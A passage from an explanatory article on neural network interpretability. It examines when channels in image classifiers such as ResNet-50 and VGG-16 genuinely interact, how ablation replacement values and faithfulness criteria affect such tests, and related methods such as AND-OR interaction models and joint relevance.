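The result is the same if removing a channel means setting it to a fixed value other than zero, because the replacement terms also cancel. Two channels in the last layer of such a network can't interact in the class score, whatever the weights or the photograph. One example is channels 1583 and 1634 of ResNet50, which Meynen and colleagues found active together in patches of several dog breeds. The pair may be a good sign of a dog, but its effect on any class score is the sum of the two channels' separate effects.

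The positions of the values don't affect the score either, because an average doesn't depend on order. In both of the earlier images, channel A has the value 0.9 at the top left. Channel B has the value 0.8 at the top left in one image and at the bottom right in the other. On the 2-by-2 grid, the averages are 0.225 and 0.2 in both images, so with weights of 4 and 5, both score 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. Shuffling the positions in each channel separately would destroy all co-location, but it wouldn't change the score.

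The position rule A ∧ B still distinguishes the two images. Co-location at this layer is a property of the images and the features computed from them, but the remaining computation does not use it. Even excellent position rules learned from the last layer of a ResNet therefore describe a regularity that the network discards in its next step.

The interaction is zero for the class score but can be nonzero for quantities derived from it. Suppose the additive network from the first table also has a constant kitchen score of 4. Softmax then gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.73 with both channels, 0.27 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither, and the four-condition formula gives an interaction of 0.24. This interaction comes from the conversion to probabilities, so tests should use the scores before softmax, as Tsang and colleagues do.

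### Where channels can interact

In earlier layers, the network combines channels before a non-linear step. Suppose a unit in the next layer calculates max(0, a + b − 1) at each position, where a and b are the values of the two channels there. If A and B coincide, the unit's output at that position is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If they lie apart, the output is zero everywhere because neither value exceeds 1 alone. Removing either channel from the first image also reduces the output to zero, so the interaction is 0.7 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.7. Here the position rule describes a combination that the network computes.

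A non-linear step makes an interaction possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the unit calculated max(0, a + b + 1) instead, the total would never be negative, so the unit would just add the channels. Most filters also cover several positions, commonly 3 by 3, so channels can interact at neighbouring positions as well as at the same position.

VGG-16 differs from ResNets after its last convolutional layer. Each unit in the first of its fully connected, or dense, layers has a separate weight for each of the 25,088 values in the final grid. Moving a channel's activity to another position therefore changes the score, and the non-linear steps between the dense layers allow interactions. However, a dense unit can combine A at the top left with B at the bottom right as easily as with B at the top left, so an interaction in these layers is not evidence that co-location matters.

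Shuffling could distinguish between the two possibilities. One test would move whole feature vectors around the grid, which changes their arrangement but keeps each vector's channels together. Another would shuffle each channel separately, which also breaks up the vectors. If separate shuffling lowers the score much more, the later layers depend on which channels are active at the same position. CoReX's masking experiment couldn't show this because it removed channels from the whole image at once.

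### When removal creates something unnatural

Every ablation requires a decision about what to put in place of the missing channel, and that decision can create or remove an interaction. Suppose that the score is max(0, a + b − 4) and both channels have a value of 4:

| Condition | Replacement value 0 | Replacement value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 4 | 4 |
| A replaced | 0 | 2 |
| B replaced | 0 | 2 |
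| Both replaced | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 4 | 0 |

If both channels usually lie between 2 and 4, the network behaves additively on real photographs. The strong interaction in the first column appears only because setting channels to zero moves the calculation into a range it never reaches in practice.

Masking parts of the image has the same weakness. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's answer, and tried different values for filling in the rest. For a photograph of a platypus, every filling value produced a set that EfficientNet-V2 still classified as a platypus, although no part of the animal was visible. Sets found with different values overlapped only partly, with Dice scores between 0.56 and 0.78. No value was consistently best across three networks and three image collections. For one network,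 zero seemed most suitable on one collection, while the lowest and highest possible values gave similar results on the other two.

Chanchal and colleagues switch off the parts of the network that correspond to the hidden region, instead of masking the image itself. Their method carries a map of the region from layer to layer and, at fixed points, changes the region's activations to zero. If nothing is hidden, the network gives exactly its original output. To test the resulting explanations, they pasted the selected pixels onto 100 plain-coloured backgrounds and checked whether the network still gave the same answer. On average, their explanations did 30 to 40% better on this test than those from masking.

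The hidden region still has some influence because a filter at its edge covers both hidden and visible pixels and mixes them in its output. Scattered masks make this worse because almost every filter then straddles an edge. The method also switches off all channels at a location together, so it can't separate A from B where they coincide. It reduces the problem of unnatural images but doesn't specify what the "off" state of a single channel should be.

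For a single channel, zero is a reasonable replacement if the channel is often zero in real photographs. If it never is, the channel's average may be better, or its feature map from a photograph of another class. Such a map is natural on its own but may not fit with the other channels. No replacement is safe in general, so it makes sense to repeat the four conditions with several. If an interaction disappears or changes sign between them, it reflects the choice of replacement more than the rule.

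### A fair comparison

The interaction also needs to be compared with those of other pairs, but random pairs can make the test too easy. *ApproxBrain* (2026) applied the four conditions to a simulated nervous system and measured how much removing neurons damaged its ability to walk. Two neurons in the walking circuit had an interaction of −0.89. The interaction is calculated from damage, so the negative sign means that losing one neuron had already destroyed the behaviour and losing the other made little further difference. For 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, the interaction was exactly zero.

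The random pairs couldn't have given any other result, because removing those neurons had no effect at all. Most channels in a convolutional network likewise contribute little to any particular class, so randomly chosen ones will tend to look additive. A better control would match the channels in strength as well as number. If removing A or B alone lowers the score by 3 points, the channels in the comparison pairs should each lower it by about 3 points too, and be active in the same photographs. Pairs that the rule learner evaluated and rejected would be especially informative. If they interact just as strongly as the pairs in the rules, the learner has no particular ability to find combinations that the network uses.

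### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Even with sound ablations, researchers who test different claims can disagree about whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared eight criteria and grouped them into three families in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Criteria in one family test whether importance values predict how the score changes. Those in another test whether the score falls when the supposedly important features are removed. Those in the third test whether these features are enough to keep the score high, or whether disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged.

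They constructed a small model in which a criterion from each family prefers a different explanation. The model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 point respectively. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features, and so pick out different pairs as the most important:

| Top two features | Error in predicting single removals | Points lost if only these remain | Points lost if these are removed |
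|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so it has the lowest error. But these two features alone give a score of only 1. Of all the pairs, features 2 and 3 give the highest score when kept, while removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most.

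Interactions cause this disagreement. In an additive model, the explanation with the correct importance values would score best on all three criteria, because the two features with the largest individual effects would also be the best pair to keep and the most damaging pair to remove. Faithfulness tests therefore give conflicting results in exactly the cases where a rule about a combination would be most interesting.

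Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation must be accurate about the model, but its intended use has to determine what it claims. Their analysis covers importance scores and selected input features, not rule sets, but the rule A ∧ B → bedroom is just as ambiguous. It could mean that A and B are enough for the answer, that the network needs both of them, or that their effects don't add up. Testing the first claim means removing everything except A and B. Testing the second means removing each of them in turn, and only the third requires all four conditions. High fidelity on ordinary photographs doesn't establish any of these claims, so authors who report that a rule is faithful should specify which of them they tested.

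### Active channels and contributing channels

Most rule learners choose channels by activation, although an active channel may have no effect on the class score or even lower it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how activation differs from contribution in ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used Integrated Gradients to calculate each channel's contribution to the predicted class's score. This technique gradually turns a neutral baseline into the photograph and adds up how the score responds. The contributions of all channels sum to the total change in the score.

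At every layer they examined, contributions were sparser than activations, so fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Sparsity also increased towards the output. In early layers, a channel that raised the score strongly at some positions usually lowered it strongly at others. In later layers, these positive and negative effects were much less closely linked. Binarised activations don't record any of this. A literal such as "channel 12 is active" is true whether the channel supports the class or opposes it.

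Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the contributions with a limited number of "modes", each a weighted group of channels that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder received no class labels, but its modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than single channels or modes learned from activations did. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Across all classes, modes based on contributions were more reliable for finding the necessary channels than modes based on activations.

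The contrast was sharper in a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units most prominent in a class's activation mode reduced performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Some of the activity that best identified a class apparently made the network less likely to predict it.

This is a good reason for a rule learner to binarise contributions instead of activations, much as CoReX does when it keeps only channels with enough positive relevance. But contributions can't replace the four conditions. In the first two columns of the table at the start of this section, the two channels together raise the score from 1 to 5. A method that divides this gain equally gives each channel 2 points in both networks, so the shares don't show the joint effect separately. Removing all the channels in a mode doesn't isolate it either, since that tests the group as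 a whole.

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the effect of this division with a hypothetical loan application. A short credit history and a high use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a refusal letter giving two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other single factor.

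### AND-OR models of a single image

One line of research puts joint effects into the explanation itself, as numbers attached to logical conditions. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, divide an input into n parts, such as image regions, and run the network on every version of it in which some parts are masked. With v(L) for the output when only the parts in L are visible, the AND effect of a set S is

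I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over all subsets L of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. For two parts, this is

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none),

the four-condition formula with everything else masked. For three parts, it compares eight conditions and isolates an effect that no single part or pair can account for.

The network's output for any masked version of the input exactly equals the sum of the AND effects of all sets of parts that are completely visible. Only one choice of AND effects makes this true for every masked version. This follows from algebra, since n parts give 2ⁿ masked versions and 2ⁿ effects, or one equation for each unknown. The match would be just as exact for an untrained network with random weights, so it is not by itself evidence that a network combines parts with "and".

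The full model adds OR effects, which apply if at least one part of a set is visible. For a masked version x′ of the image, its output is

h(x′) = Σ I_and(S) × [all parts of S visible] + Σ I_or(S) × [at least one part of S visible].

There are now twice as many effects as outputs, so many sets of effect values fit the outputs exactly. The method picks one with the smallest sum of absolute values, because this tends to leave few nonzero effects.

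That preference doesn't always determine the logic. The scores 5, 2, 2 and 1 from the first table fit a model that starts at 1 and adds 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for "A and B", but they also fit one that starts at 1 and adds 1 for "A or B" and 3 for "A and B". Both versions have a total size of 4. Similarly, the additive scores 5, 3, 3 and 1 fit a model where A and B add 2 each, or one where "A or B" adds 2 and "A and B" adds another 2. An AND effect in such a model therefore doesn't prove that there is a non-additive interaction. With two parts, the interaction is the AND effect of the pair minus its OR effect. This is 2 for the first set of scores and 0 for the additive ones, in agreement with the four conditions.

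Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) claim that real networks need few effects. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, they tested this on VGG-16, three ResNets, several language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. For photographs, they divided an early layer's grid into 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation as the parts. To mask a block, they set all its channels to fixed values. Ten parts give 1,024 masked versions and 2,048 possible effects. Depending on the network, only about 10 to 79 effects per input were large enough to matter. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

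Describing 1,024 outputs with 100 numbers is a real simplification. However, the effects were calculated from those same outputs, so the test measures how well they summarise those outputs, not how well they predict new ones. The other 15 blocks of each photograph stayed visible throughout. Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of large effects, which holds if the network's average confidence rises as more parts become visible and does so smoothly. They report that most inputs meet both conditions.

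### From one image to a class

An AND-OR model, like FocaLogic's formulas, applies to only one image, because the same block may show something else in another image. A class-wide rule such as NeSyFOLD's also applies to new photographs, but it contains no effect sizes, and its "and" is inferred from examples without any intervention.

Using parts with fixed meanings narrows this gap. Zhang and colleagues marked nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, in 50 portraits of people with glasses, and calculated the effects of their combinations in a ResNet-50 trained to detect glasses. On average, the 100 most common combinations included 83.0% of the important ones in a portrait. This percentage measures whether the same combinations matter in different portraits, regardless of whether they raise or lower the score.

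Larger combinations were less dependable. When two VGG-16 networks were trained on separate halves of the same image collection, more than 70% of the effect of single regions in one network also appeared in the other, compared with 32.75% for combinations of six regions. Combinations of many regions also grew stronger late in training, when the network began to overfit. If channels behave similarly, long conjunctions are more likely than short ones to reflect chance patterns in the training data.

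The same mathematics could be applied with channels as the parts. One could take ten channels from a rule set, run the network on each bedroom photograph with all 1,024 combinations of those channels kept or replaced, and average the AND effects over the class. The rule was learned from the channels' activity, and this would measure their combined effects, though the same doubts about replacement values would apply. It would also go against the view of Zhang and colleagues that these effects belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons. They accept that AND-OR effects are only one possible way to represent what a network has learned.

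### Joint relevance across layers

Running every combination soon takes a lot of computation, so *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) estimates joint effects by tracing the score backwards. The method divides the score among all paths through the network, each passing through one neuron per layer. The joint relevance of two channels in different layers is the total score assigned to the paths that go through both.

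They checked these estimates against the four-condition formula on 100 ImageNet photographs. For pairs of channels in different layers of VGG-16, the correlation was 0.53. The drop in the score from removing both channels, without accounting for the two single removals, had a correlation of only 0.04. For groups of similar positions, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.40 for the estimates and 0.34 for joint removal alone. In a small network for handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 for pairs of neurons but 0.45 for sets of three.

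When two channels are in different layers, the formula measures something different from an interaction within one layer. Suppose channel A passes its value of 1 to channel B in the next layer, and B passes it to the score. The score is then 1 when both channels are present and 0 in the other three conditions, so the interaction is 1 even though the calculation is linear. The result shows that information flows from A through B. Most rule sets combine channels from a single layer, but the method has no corresponding score for two such channels because no path passes through both.
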